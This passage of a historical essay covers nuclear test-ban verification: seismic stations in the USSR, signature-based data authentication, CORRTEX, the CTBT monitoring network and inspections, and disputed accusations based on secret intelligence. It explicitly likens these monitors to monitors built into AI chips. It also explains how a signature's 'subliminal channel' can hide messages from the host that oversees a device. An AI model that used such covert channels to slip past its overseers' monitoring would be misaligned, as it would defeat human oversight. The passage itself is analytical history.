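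The seismologists agreed on more than the diplomats did. *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* (York, 1979) reported agreement on most specifications for the seismic part of the borehole package, and a working group settled the rest in March 1980. But the Soviet side reacted coolly to an American offer of joint trials in the Soviet Union and Alaska, and the parties had still not agreed on the number of stations on British territory or the source of the equipment. Soviet troops had by then invaded Afghanistan, and relations were too poor for either side to make concessions. The talks adjourned in November 1980 and did not resume.

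### Trusting data that passed through Soviet hands

The Soviet Union would control the shed, the power supply and the road at any seismic station on its soil. At Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, the mathematician Gustavus Simmons and his colleagues worked on how the United States could still trust the data. The Americans had to know that nobody had altered it, for instance by replacing the record of an explosion with an hour from a quiet day, and the Soviets needed assurance that the device sent only seismic data. The designers of a monitor built into an AI chip would face the same two demands.

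Ordinary encryption would have satisfied only Washington. If the device scrambled its data with a key that only the Americans held, they would notice any tampering, but the host would be letting an unreadable stream leave the country. Simmons proposed authentication without secrecy, in which the data stay readable and carry a check that the host cannot forge. Public-key cryptography, which researchers had first published in 1976, made this practical. It uses a pair of matched keys, and someone who knows the public key cannot feasibly work out the private one. In outline, the method works like this:

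1. The builders put the private key inside the sealed package, which destroys the key if anyone opens it.
2. The device adds the time to each stretch of data and uses the private key to calculate a long number from the result, called a signature.
3. It sends out the data in readable form, followed by the signature.
4. The host reads the data and uses the public key to confirm that the signature matches them.
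5. The monitoring side runs the same check, which fails if anyone has changed a digit of the data or put a new date on an old recording.

The host can check signatures without being able to make them. If the Americans had kept a copy of the private key, they could have fabricated a signed record of a Soviet explosion. Simmons later worked on schemes in which several parties authenticate each record, so that none can forge one alone.

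A signature protects a reading only after the sensor has taken it. If the host could shake or muffle the seismometer, the device would sign a false reading. This would be hard in a deep borehole, and the false signal would also have to fit the records of other stations. The portable seismometers that Kennedy had wanted visitors to bring could have exposed some of this tampering.

The signature itself could hide a message. It looks like a random number, and some signing methods allow many valid signatures for the same data. A dishonest designer could make the device choose among them according to a secret pattern, which an accomplice could decode without the host's knowledge.

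*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces this discovery to a plan the United States was considering in 1978. The plan would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. In this case the United States was the host, and the reports needed signatures that Moscow could verify and Washington could not forge. A hidden message of ten binary digits could have identified a single silo, because ten digits have 1,024 combinations.

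The danger was smaller with a seismometer, because its secret messages could contain only what it could measure, and an instrument at the bottom of a hole picks up little except ground movement.

### The scientists' stations, 1986

The first American seismographs near the Soviet test site came from a private agreement. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three stations around the test site in Kazakhstan and three around the one in Nevada. That July, American university seismologists and their Soviet colleagues began recording at Karkaralinsk, about 200 kilometres from the Kazakhstan site. They later added stations at Bayanaul and Karasu.

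The stations had instruments at the surface and in boreholes, and recorded the data digitally. They needed Simmons's signatures less, because scientists from both countries worked there and shared the results. The ground was very quiet, which makes small explosions easier to detect. In 1987 the stations recorded chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons that Soviet engineers set off for calibration.

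The Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing in August 1985 and was urging the United States to do the same. The stations were therefore good publicity for Moscow, and at first there were no Soviet nuclear tests for them to record. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, officials required the scientists to switch the instruments off during nuclear explosions. The project showed that foreigners could run seismographs in a closed military region, which Soviet governments had resisted for decades, but it is much weaker evidence that Moscow would have let them record a weapons test.

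### The Joint Verification Experiment, 1988

The Reagan administration, which was accusing Moscow of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit, did not think distant seismographs could measure yield accurately enough. According to *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, the administration turned instead to CORRTEX, an American technique that measures the shock wave at the test site.

*Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods* explains that these methods work because a larger explosion sends out a shock wave that is faster at first. Before the test, engineers run a cable down a hole close to the bomb. As the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, electrical pulses sent along it return sooner and sooner. Their timing shows how far the wave has travelled at each moment. Analysts also need to know the type of rock, because it affects the wave's speed too.

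CORRTEX can show whether a declared explosion was too large, but it cannot find a secret one, because someone has to install the cable beforehand. It is also more intrusive than a seismograph, because foreign technicians spend weeks at a weapons test site and their cable might pick up electrical signals from the bomb.

The two governments tried such measurements in 1988, when Soviet specialists measured an American test in Nevada in August and American specialists measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan in September. Seismologists also recorded the tests. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion of the joint verification experiment* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) used four stations between about 160 and 740 kilometres from the Soviet test. The peak ground speed was more than 70 times as high at the nearest station (0.75 centimetres a second) as at the farthest (0.01).

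Priestley and colleagues used waves that travel through the earth's crust to estimate a yield of 118 kilotons, close to the other seismic estimate of 113. Their formula came from Nevada. P-wave formulas from there had overstated Soviet yields because of hot rock, which crustal waves largely avoid. One explosion cannot establish how accurate a method usually is. Still, the administration had wanted the experiment to demonstrate the value of CORRTEX, and it also produced good evidence that seismographs could measure yields adequately.

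### The 1990 protocol

On 1 June 1990, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. If one country planned a test above 50 kilotons, the other could measure the shock wave at the site and record the explosion at three designated seismic stations in the testing country. For tests above 35 kilotons, the other country could send inspectors to examine the site and collect rock samples.

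The protocol avoided several of the problems that had blocked the stations of the 1970s. The visiting side had to bring two identical sets of equipment, and the host chose which set the visitors would use and could inspect the other. Inspection reassured the host about what the equipment did more directly than any specification could, but it also exposed the visitors' technology.

Reciprocity was also simpler, because the American and Soviet governments each had a large test site and each accepted three stations monitored by the other side. The ten stations that Moscow had wanted in Britain and its dependent territories would have had almost nothing to monitor. The station locations were fixed in advance at Arti, Novosibirsk and Obninsk in the Soviet Union and in Oklahoma, South Dakota and Washington state in the United States. None was next to a test site, and the host knew when the other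 side would be recording.

A host would also have wanted to read the data a foreign device sent out, and Simmons had shown that a design could allow this without letting the host forge the data. In 1980 the negotiators had such a design and an agreed seismometer, but their governments still installed nothing. Gorbachev's willingness to admit foreigners probably mattered more than any improvement in the equipment. The 150-kiloton limit also required less of the instruments than a complete ban would have.

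The protocol came into force on 11 December 1990. Soviet and later Russian specialists used it to measure American tests in Nevada in 1991 and 1992. American teams never measured a Soviet test under it, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last one in October 1990.

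## From national seismographs to the test-ban monitoring network

In June 1968 the United States and Norway agreed to build a large array of seismometers in south-eastern Norway, where the geology was good for recording Soviet tests. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for it. In 2000 the same array, by then much smaller, became the first certified station of the International Monitoring System, the sensor network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, scientists who worked there, tell its history in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*.

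The array did its original job well. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, specialists compared its recordings with American and Soviet test records after the Cold War and found that it had missed nothing. But the Soviet Union had little reason to accept recordings from an American-funded array in a NATO country as proof. Countries with no seismologists of their own would also need a reason to trust such data.

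### The Group of Scientific Experts

Diplomats had consulted seismologists from time to time since 1958. After one such meeting in Geneva in July 1973, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment, decided that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a mandate from governments, according to *The GSE Story* by Console (2025), an Italian member of the group that resulted. Sweden took the idea to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, which created the Group of Scientific Experts on 22 July 1976.

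The forum asked the group to specify an international system for detecting, locating and identifying seismic events. The system would need a network of existing and planned stations, a way to send their data quickly, and centres to process it. The group's task did not include negotiating a ban. American, Soviet, Indian and Pakistani experts attended early sessions, and a Chinese expert was taking part by 1986.

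The group divided the data into two levels. Level I was a short description of each signal, such as its arrival time, strength and main frequency. In the late 1970s, analysts at each station read these measurements off the seismograms by eye, and their national centres sent them by telex over the lines that weather services used. Level II was the recorded waveform, which took up far more space, so other countries would ask for it only when an event looked interesting.

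The first worldwide test, in 1984, relied on Level I data. This was cheap, but a country suspected of cheating would decide what its own seismograms showed. In 1986 the Soviet Union itself proposed exchanging waveforms. The second test, in 1991, included them and used faster links, some by satellite. Experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, processed the results.

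Four centres working from the same records can produce four different lists of earthquakes, which someone then has to reconcile. For the third test, from January 1995 to February 2000, the group used a single prototype centre in Arlington. The group planned for 58 primary stations, which would send data continuously, and 93 auxiliary ones. More than 50 countries took part. The centre's analysts reviewed 99,212 events, about 50 a day, and published them in bulletins that the American and international earthquake services used to improve their own. The prototype also began collecting data from sensors that detected sound in the air and sea or sampled radioactivity. Its software went to Vienna, where the permanent centre now operates.

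The scientists got this far without a treaty partly because they worked mainly with natural earthquakes, which no government needs to hide. They used existing stations, and institutions at home paid most of the cost. They had long mandates and chose their own leaders. Above all, they did not have to settle how many inspections a country would accept or who could accuse whom. In 1980 American, British and Soviet negotiators abandoned their Geneva talks without agreeing on ten seismic stations for British territory. The scientists kept meeting in Geneva, and held their first worldwide technical test while relations between Washington and Moscow were very poor.

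But the experts could not make governments want a ban. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, and formal negotiations began only in January 1994. Ringdal and colleagues write that the negotiators then drew heavily on the group's results. They took part in the group and had reason to credit it, but the treaty supports their account. It provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, a design similar to the one the group was testing.

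### Four technologies and one data centre

The UN General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with five abstentions. It bans every nuclear explosion, so the network has to cover the air and the oceans as well as the ground. The station numbers below come from the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a study for the US government.

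| Network | Stations | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 50 | Waves in the ground, sent to Vienna continuously |
| Auxiliary seismic | 120 | Waves in the ground, sent on request |
| Infrasound | 60 | Sound in the air too low for people to hear |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive particles, and at 40 stations xenon gas |

Another 16 laboratories analyse samples, bringing the total to 337 facilities. The seismic, infrasound and hydroacoustic stations can show that something exploded, but a large chemical explosion makes the same kinds of waves. Radioactive particles or gas can show that an explosion was nuclear. Xenon is especially useful for identifying underground tests because it hardly reacts with anything and can seep out through cracks in the rock.

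The treaty avoids the 1970s quarrel over whose equipment would stand on Soviet soil. Each host country owns and operates its stations. An international secretariat supervises and certifies them, and pays most of the running costs except at auxiliary stations. The host could still tamper with a station, so the system authenticates the data and uses devices that detect intruders. Any member state can receive all the data and keep its own copy. The planners spread the stations evenly around the world rather than placing them to watch particular countries, which also made it easier for governments to accept them.

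The International Data Centre in Vienna combines the signals, publishes bulletins of events and sets aside those that are clearly earthquakes. It does not announce that a country has tested a bomb. *Article IV*, a US commentary on the treaty published by the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the secretariat has no power to state any conclusion about compliance. Ringdal and colleagues contrast this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which makes such assessments itself. Under the test-ban treaty, each government has to reach its own verdict, and a government without seismologists will probably rely on someone else's. But this arrangement gives states less reason to fear that an international body might turn against them.

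Construction was quick at first and then slowed. The secretariat had certified 3 stations by October 2000 and 264 by February 2011. Ringdal and colleagues counted 303 certified facilities in late 2021, 90 per cent of the total. The University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026) still put the figure at about 90 per cent this November. It describes how engineers installed the infrasound station that the secretariat certified on 5 October at Palmer Station in Antarctica. The engineers crossed the Drake Passage in a sailing boat, while a cargo ship carried about eight tons of equipment. The station runs on solar power and batteries and must be online at least 98 per cent of the time.

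### The North Korean tests

North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests, and the network detected all of them. The data centre's body-wave magnitudes were approximately:

| Date | Magnitude |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 |

The first test is the most informative, because it was the smallest and the network was unfinished. Tibor Tóth, who then headed the treaty's preparatory organisation, wrote in a preface to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) that 20 stations detected it when only 60 per cent of the network was in place.

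American scientists had estimated in 2002 that, if nobody tried to hide the explosion, the finished network would detect and identify one kiloton or more with high confidence in any environment. It would detect underground explosions as small as 10 to 100 tons, though inspectors might have to visit the site of anything below a few kilotons to confirm that it was nuclear. Under water, it would detect explosions as small as one ton. The National Research Council repeats these figures.

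The formula for the Soviet site in Kazakhstan converts these yields to magnitudes of about 4.45 for one kiloton, 3.7 for 100 tons and 2.95 for 10 tons. The 2006 test therefore had a lower magnitude than a one-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan would have had, but it was still well above the expected limit of detection. The same formula gives yields of about a third of a kiloton for the 2006 test and about 160 kilotons for the 2017 test when applied to their magnitudes. These estimates are very rough because North Korea has never published measurements that would let seismologists calibrate its test site, and because the depth of each explosion also affects its magnitude.

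Proving that the explosions were nuclear was harder. About two weeks after the 2006 test, a station in northern Canada detected xenon consistent with a release from North Korea. The network detected none from the larger 2009 test. Few people doubted that the 2009 test was nuclear, because the North Korean government had announced it, but if the government had denied it, the network would have had no xenon evidence to refute the denial.

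North Korea wanted the world to know about its tests, and it used the same site each time. A country that wanted to hide a test would make it small, and might fire it in a large cavity to muffle the signal or near a mine where big blasts are common. The National Research Council calls using a cavity or a mine the only plausible ways to evade the network, and thinks both would be difficult. India announced two tests of less than a kiloton on 13 May 1998, but seismologists outside the country found no signal from either. The permanent network hardly existed then, but the case suggests that very small tests can escape notice even when people know when and where to look.

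### What national means still add

The network was never meant to replace national technical means (NTM). The National Research Council judges American monitoring superior to the international system, because the United States can concentrate on the countries that worry it and use sensors the treaty's network lacks. American satellites, for example, can detect the flash, radiation and electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion.

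The two systems also overlap, and in 2012 they shared 22 seismic and 3 hydroacoustic stations. The international network gives the United States data from places where it cannot easily put its own instruments. American diplomats can also cite this data to other governments, which already have it. Much of the United States' own evidence is classified, so Washington may be unable to use it to persuade them. This limit matters most when a state makes an accusation that the shared data cannot settle, as the United States has done over an event in China in 2020.

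### The dispute over national intelligence

During the negotiations, some states wanted to keep NTM out of the treaty. They argued that countries with better sensors would use them selectively, and that the resulting intelligence should not be grounds for an inspection. The United States and several others insisted that it should be. FAS describes the dispute without naming the objectors, but China's position is fairly clear. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a sympathetic account from a Stanford research centre, reports that the Chinese delegation held out to the end over possible abuse of inspections. When China signed the treaty, it declared that it firmly opposed any abuse of verification rights, including through espionage or human intelligence, that infringed its sovereignty.

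Both sides had a point. The treaty promises all members an "equal right of verification", but FAS reads this as covering only the international measures. A country without satellites gains nothing directly from a right to use them. But excluding NTM would have meant ignoring some of the best evidence available, and the states able to collect that evidence would have kept doing so.

Under the resulting Article IV, paragraph 5, members may use information from NTM as long as they obtain it in line with international law, "including that of respect for the sovereignty of States" (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996). The 1972 ABM Treaty had a similar reference to international law but did not mention sovereignty. States with doubts about NTM proposed adding it. The United States maintains that the addition changes nothing, since international law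 already requires respect for sovereignty.

That is probably right for satellites, which had been flying over other countries for more than thirty years. It is less clear for an aircraft that crosses a border or a sensor that an agent hides near a test site. A state that objected to either could cite the sovereignty clause, and the treaty has no list of permitted sensors to settle the matter. The American commentary defines NTM broadly, to include satellites, ships, aircraft and ground stations, as well as sensors like those in the network that a state owns and runs itself.

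Paragraph 6 forbids members to interfere with the international stations or with NTM that operate in accordance with paragraph 5. But Article IV also preserves each state's right to protect sensitive places and activities unrelated to the treaty, and it contains no general ban on deliberate concealment like the one in the 1972 agreements. A government could put a roof over a weapons laboratory at its test site and say that the work inside was unrelated to the treaty.

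### How a state would get an inspection

Any member can ask for an on-site inspection anywhere under another member's control, or in places such as the high seas that no state controls. It can base the request on data from the international network, on "relevant technical information" from NTM, or on both. The word "technical" suggests that an informer's report would not be enough. The request then goes through these steps:

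1. The requesting state sends the location and time of the suspected explosion, the boundaries of the area to be searched, and all the data behind its request. These go to the treaty organisation's Director-General and to its Executive Council, which has 51 member states.
2. The Director-General informs the suspected state within six hours and asks for an explanation, which is due within 72 hours.
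3. The Council votes within 96 hours of receiving the request. An inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour.
4. The inspectors arrive within six days of the request.
5. They report on their progress within 25 days of the Council's approval, and continue unless a majority of the Council votes to stop them.

An inspection can last 60 days, and the Council can add up to 70 more. The early deadlines are short because some traces of an explosion disappear quickly. Inspectors must start with the least intrusive methods and need a separate vote before they can drill for radioactive samples. The host can keep them out of sensitive places but must then make every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way.

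The voting rule for inspections was one of the last things the negotiators settled. Some delegations wanted a "red light" system, in which an inspection would go ahead unless the Council voted to stop it. Others wanted a "green light" system, in which the Council would have to approve it first, and some of these asked for a two-thirds majority. The negotiators chose the green light system for starting an inspection and set the threshold at 30 of the Council's 51 votes, halfway between a simple majority (26) and two-thirds (34). Once an inspection has started, the red light system applies, so it continues unless the Council votes to stop it.

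No country has a veto, which the Soviet Union had demanded in 1958. But an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so a powerful state could block an inspection by persuading only 22 members to abstain. Under the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the treaty's organisation, the Council can suspend a state's right to request inspections and to serve on the Council if that state makes a frivolous request.

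States with strong intelligence services thus got their data admitted, even as the only basis for an inspection request. The states that feared abuse got the vote, the penalties and the limits on what inspectors can do. They also gained from the rule that a request must include all the data behind it. A government that wants an inspection has to decide how much of its secret evidence to show other states, including the suspect, so it will often have reason to rely first on the international network's data.

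Many governments had little say in this bargain. The five declared nuclear powers consulted weekly alongside the main talks, according to CISAC. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) reports that the five made deals among themselves on important parts of the verification text, while other states were left trying to influence the preamble.

### A network without a treaty in force

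The treaty has still not entered into force. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it takes effect only 180 days after the last of 44 named countries ratifies it. China was one of the states that insisted on including every country able to carry out a nuclear test.

Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and the US Senate voted against ratification in October 1999. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000, but President Vladimir Putin signed a law withdrawing the ratification in November 2023, saying that this matched the American position. Russia is still a signatory. According to Johnson, nine ratifications were also missing at the end of 2008. Only Indonesia has ratified since then, and Russia's withdrawal brought the number missing back to nine.

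Ratifications by countries outside the list of 44 do not bring the date closer. Tonga's ratification in 2026 meant that every country in the Pacific region had ratified, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026), but Tonga is not on the list.

The monitoring network operates anyway, because the treaty's signatories set up a Preparatory Commission to build it and have let it run in the meantime. They fund the network through regular contributions and receive its data. The data also have other uses, which helps maintain support. The network recorded the earthquake behind the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami and tracked radioactivity from the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. In August 2026, however, the European Union was worried about a frozen budget and told countries behind on their contributions to pay.

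The commission cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty is in force, so for now it can only rehearse them. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, searched part of Namibia for signs of an imaginary nuclear test. Some played the inspectors, others the suspected state and the states that had asked for the inspection. Robert Floyd, who heads the commission's secretariat, described the exercise in a Kommersant interview, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026), and said it alarmed him when states contemplated a return to testing.

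The promise not to interfere with the network or with NTM is not yet binding either, and Russia has shown why this could matter. In August 2019, after a fatal explosion at a Russian missile test range, several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data to Vienna for days. Asked about the gap, Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that sharing the data was voluntary.

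## Public accusations that rest on secret intelligence

In 1969, while preparing for the SALT talks, American officials wrote a paper on the "Possible Consequences for Intelligence Capabilities of Revealing Detection of a Violation". If a satellite photographed a forbidden missile and the United States published the picture, Moscow would learn what the camera could see and might hide the next missile better. If the United States made the accusation but kept the picture secret, other governments would have to take its word.

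NASA's open satellite, proposed that year, was meant to avoid this choice. Analysts would have used secret photographs to learn where to look, and diplomats would have shown the open satellite's photographs of the same place. By 1972 the NRO was asking whether admitting to the satellites would help in "establishing within the government" that a violation had occurred, as well as in challenging Moscow about it. Many of the American officials who would have to respond to a violation were not cleared to see the evidence.

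A government that detects cheating but can't convince anyone else of it may deter very little. Ikle (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection would not stop a violator who expected to gain more from cheating than he would lose if caught. He considered four possible consequences for the violator: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the position that country would have had without the agreement, and measures that went further. The injured country can take military measures on secret evidence alone, but it can't turn world opinion against the violator with evidence that nobody outside its government has seen.

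Disclosing intelligence can also teach a violator how to avoid detection. After a former CIA employee sold Moscow the manual for the KH-11 satellite, the Soviet Union began moving some weapons out of range of the satellite's cameras when it passed over, according to unnamed sources in *Soviets Learned of Spy Satellite From U.S. Manual*, a 1978 newspaper story. This is a worst case for disclosure, because a manual reveals far more than a single photograph.

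### The Cuban photographs, 1962

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building missile bases in Cuba and that the US Navy would turn back ships carrying weapons there. Valerian Zorin, by then the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that the American evidence was false. On 25 October his American counterpart, Adlai Stevenson, demanded that he answer yes or no to whether the Soviet Union was placing missiles in Cuba, and then displayed enlarged aerial photographs on easels.

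Three of Stevenson's photographs showed the same area near San Cristóbal. In late August it was open countryside. In mid-October there were tents, vehicles and new roads, and a day later there were missile trailers and launching equipment. Delegates with no training could see that something had changed, though they needed the American labels to know that the long shapes were missiles. The analysts who wrote the labels also had Soviet missile manuals from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and British intelligence. Stevenson mentioned neither Penkovsky nor the reconnaissance satellites.

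The photographs came from aircraft, and publishing them revealed little new about American surveillance capabilities. Soviet forces had shot down a U-2 in 1960 and recovered its camera and film, so Moscow already knew what the aircraft could photograph. Stevenson also offered a way to check his claim, by challenging the Soviet Union to ask Cuba to let a United Nations team visit the sites.

Zorin replied that Stevenson had shown photographs to the United Nations before. In April 1961 Stevenson had held up a picture of a bomber that he said a Cuban defector had flown to Florida. The CIA had painted the aircraft to look Cuban without telling Stevenson. But three days after the confrontation in the Security Council, Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, which confirmed that they existed.

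It is harder to say how many governments the display convinced. The American blockade was already in force by the time of the display, and the Organization of American States had endorsed it on 23 October, though NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, credits the display with preparing the world for the blockade. President de Gaulle gave his support before he looked at the photographs an American envoy had brought to Paris, reasoning that a great power would not act without evidence.

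The centre compares Stevenson's presentation with Colin Powell's in February 2003. Powell, the secretary of state, showed the Security Council satellite images and played intercepted conversations to prove that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. He revealed more kinds of secret evidence than Stevenson had, but he was wrong, and American inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. The images were genuine, but his audience depended on American analysts to say what the buildings and lorries in them were for. People have remembered Powell's accusation whenever American officials have made later ones.

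### The flash of 22 September 1979

American Vela satellites watched for nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space, which the Limited Test Ban Treaty had banned in 1963. The Space Review calls them, in effect, the first satellites used for treaty verification. Their light sensors looked for the double flash of a nuclear fireball, which is extremely bright for an instant, dims as its shock wave heats the surrounding air until it blocks the light, and brightens again as the shock wave thins. Few natural events produce this kind of flash.

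On 22 September 1979 a Vela satellite recorded a double flash somewhere over the ocean between southern Africa and Antarctica. The flash was consistent with an explosion of about two or three kilotons. The suspects were South Africa and Israel, both parties to the 1963 treaty. The Carter administration accused nobody, and the public learned of the flash a month later from a television report.

The evidence was ambiguous. The satellite was ten years old, and its sensor for the electromagnetic pulse of an explosion no longer worked. The readings from its two light sensors differed for the second flash in a way not seen in earlier explosions. American aircraft searched for radioactive debris and found none. Frank Press, the seismologist who had gone to Moscow in 1963 and was now Carter's science adviser, appointed a panel of outside scientists. In 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was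 probably not from a nuclear explosion and might have been sunlight reflected from debris after a tiny meteoroid struck the satellite.

Other government scientists disagreed. The Naval Research Laboratory found underwater sound signals that it thought came from an explosion. The government published the panel's report but kept most of the laboratory's work secret, so outside researchers could not weigh the two conclusions against each other. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had carried out a test. In 2018 the physicists Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued, partly from traces of radioactive iodine in Australian sheep, that the flash was a nuclear test. Their case is good, but it depends on old measurements of very small amounts of iodine.

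The administration had political reasons to accept the doubt. A 1977 law would have required it to cut off aid to Israel if Israel had tested a bomb, and Carter had helped negotiate peace between Israel and Egypt only months earlier. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicising violations often weakens international rules, because other states learn that cheating is more common than they thought and feel more threatened by the cheat. Governments that enforce the rules and understand this risk therefore publicise only some violations. The Vela case fits their account, but an administration that was truly unsure would also have kept quiet.

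### The 9M729 missile

The INF Treaty's ban on ground-launched missiles began at a range of 500 kilometres, and the treaty's inspections ended in 2001. In 2013 American diplomats privately told Russia that it had tested a banned cruise missile, and in July 2014 the State Department accused Russia publicly. The department didn't name the missile, and Russian officials answered that they could not tell which missile it meant. American officials published the designation, 9M729, in late 2017.

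The treaty had an exception that made the charge hard to explain. A country could test a cruise missile meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, even to long range. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, described how Russia had used this exception, first flying the 9M729 well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then flying the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Either series of tests could look lawful by itself, but together they gave Russia a missile that could fly to a forbidden range from a mobile launcher.

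The argument holds only if the missile was the same in both series, and the United States did not publish its evidence for that. It said it had given Russia more detail, including the names of companies that made the missile and the coordinates of tests. Moscow could have used such details to work out how the United States got its information, but it already knew where and when it had tested, so telling Russia was less damaging to Washington than publishing the details would have been.

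For years, NATO governments had expressed only concern, though some had seen classified American evidence. In December 2018 their foreign ministers jointly declared that Russia had broken the treaty. Russia never accepted this, and in January 2019 it showed foreign military attachés a launcher and a missile canister and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. The United States and several allies stayed away with good reason, because nobody can judge a missile's range from a closed canister. But the public had no better evidence for the American accusation. When the United States left the treaty that August, it had persuaded its allies, but neither it nor they had found a way to make Russia give up the missile.

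### The alleged Chinese test of June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. A 2019 State Department report had raised only "concerns". DiNanno said that China had used decoupling to hide its explosions and was preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons.

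Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation's secretariat, answered the same day that its international network had detected nothing with the characteristics of a nuclear test on the day of the alleged test. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the event's time as 9:18 Greenwich time and its magnitude as 2.75. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the new evidence included a tiny tremor at a remote station in Kazakhstan. *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (Al Arabiya, 2026) identifies the station as PS23, which belongs to the international network. The United States had therefore chosen a record that it could cite without revealing a secret, because other governments could already look it up.

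In a second statement, published by the CTBTO (2026), Floyd said the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart". Their estimated positions are about 60 kilometres from each other, though the error in each could be large for events this weak. He said that the network could identify explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, that both events were far below that level, and that the data alone could not show their cause. His two statements are compatible, but anyone who had read only the first might have thought the sensors had recorded nothing.

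The American claim is physically possible. The formula for the old Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where the rock is also hard, gives a yield of about 5 tons for a magnitude of 2.75 if nobody muffled the explosion. China tested in granite and other rock, where muffling, known as decoupling, is less effective than in salt. Liang cites an American estimate of a factor of 20 to 40. If that factor applies to the yield, as Liang uses it, the explosion would have been about 110 to 220 tons. If it applies to the ground movement, the explosion would have been about 300 to 740 tons. These figures are rough because the formula comes from another site and from much larger explosions. According to the same American study, a test between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a country improve its weapon designs, so the violation would have mattered.

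An ordinary small earthquake could leave the same record. NORSAR, the Norwegian foundation that runs the array built to watch Soviet tests, also found a signal from the region. Its compressional waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as they would be from an explosion. But some earthquakes produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them, and NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found no sign of a test that day at China's former test site. This is only weak evidence against a test, because a small explosion deep underground may not disturb the surface.

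On 11 February Lin Jian, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. The Chinese embassy in Washington repeated this after the second American disclosure, UNN reported. A denial from the accused is weak evidence, but the point about motive deserves an answer, because a government that wants to test can use the accusation whether or not it is true. President Donald Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno recalled that announcement immediately before he described the Chinese tests.

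The United States may have better evidence that it has not released, such as intercepted messages or a human source's report. None of the outside analysts could confirm the claim from the evidence it did release. An inspection might settle the question, but as Floyd pointed out, nobody can request one until the treaty is in force. Some evidence has also been lost, because the xenon that inspectors would look for decays within weeks and the United States made its accusation more than five years after the event. Inspectors would now have to find the cavity and drill into it.

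### Giving the intelligence to an international body

Governments with good evidence of cheating often keep it to themselves. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, argues that they would often like to reveal it but fear exposing the sources and methods behind it. Carnegie and Carson propose that an international organisation that can keep secrets can help by receiving the intelligence, analysing it and acting on it without passing it on. This is nearly the opposite of what scholars usually expect such organisations to do, which is to make information public.

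Their main case is the International Atomic Energy Agency. They collected data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the agency became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

The first finding is easier to accept than the second. The agency tightened its handling of intelligence after 1991, when inspectors discovered how much of Iraq's weapons programme they had missed. But the Cold War ended and the agency gained wider inspection powers in the same years, and either change could also have reduced the number of secret facilities. It is also impossible to count the facilities that remain undiscovered.

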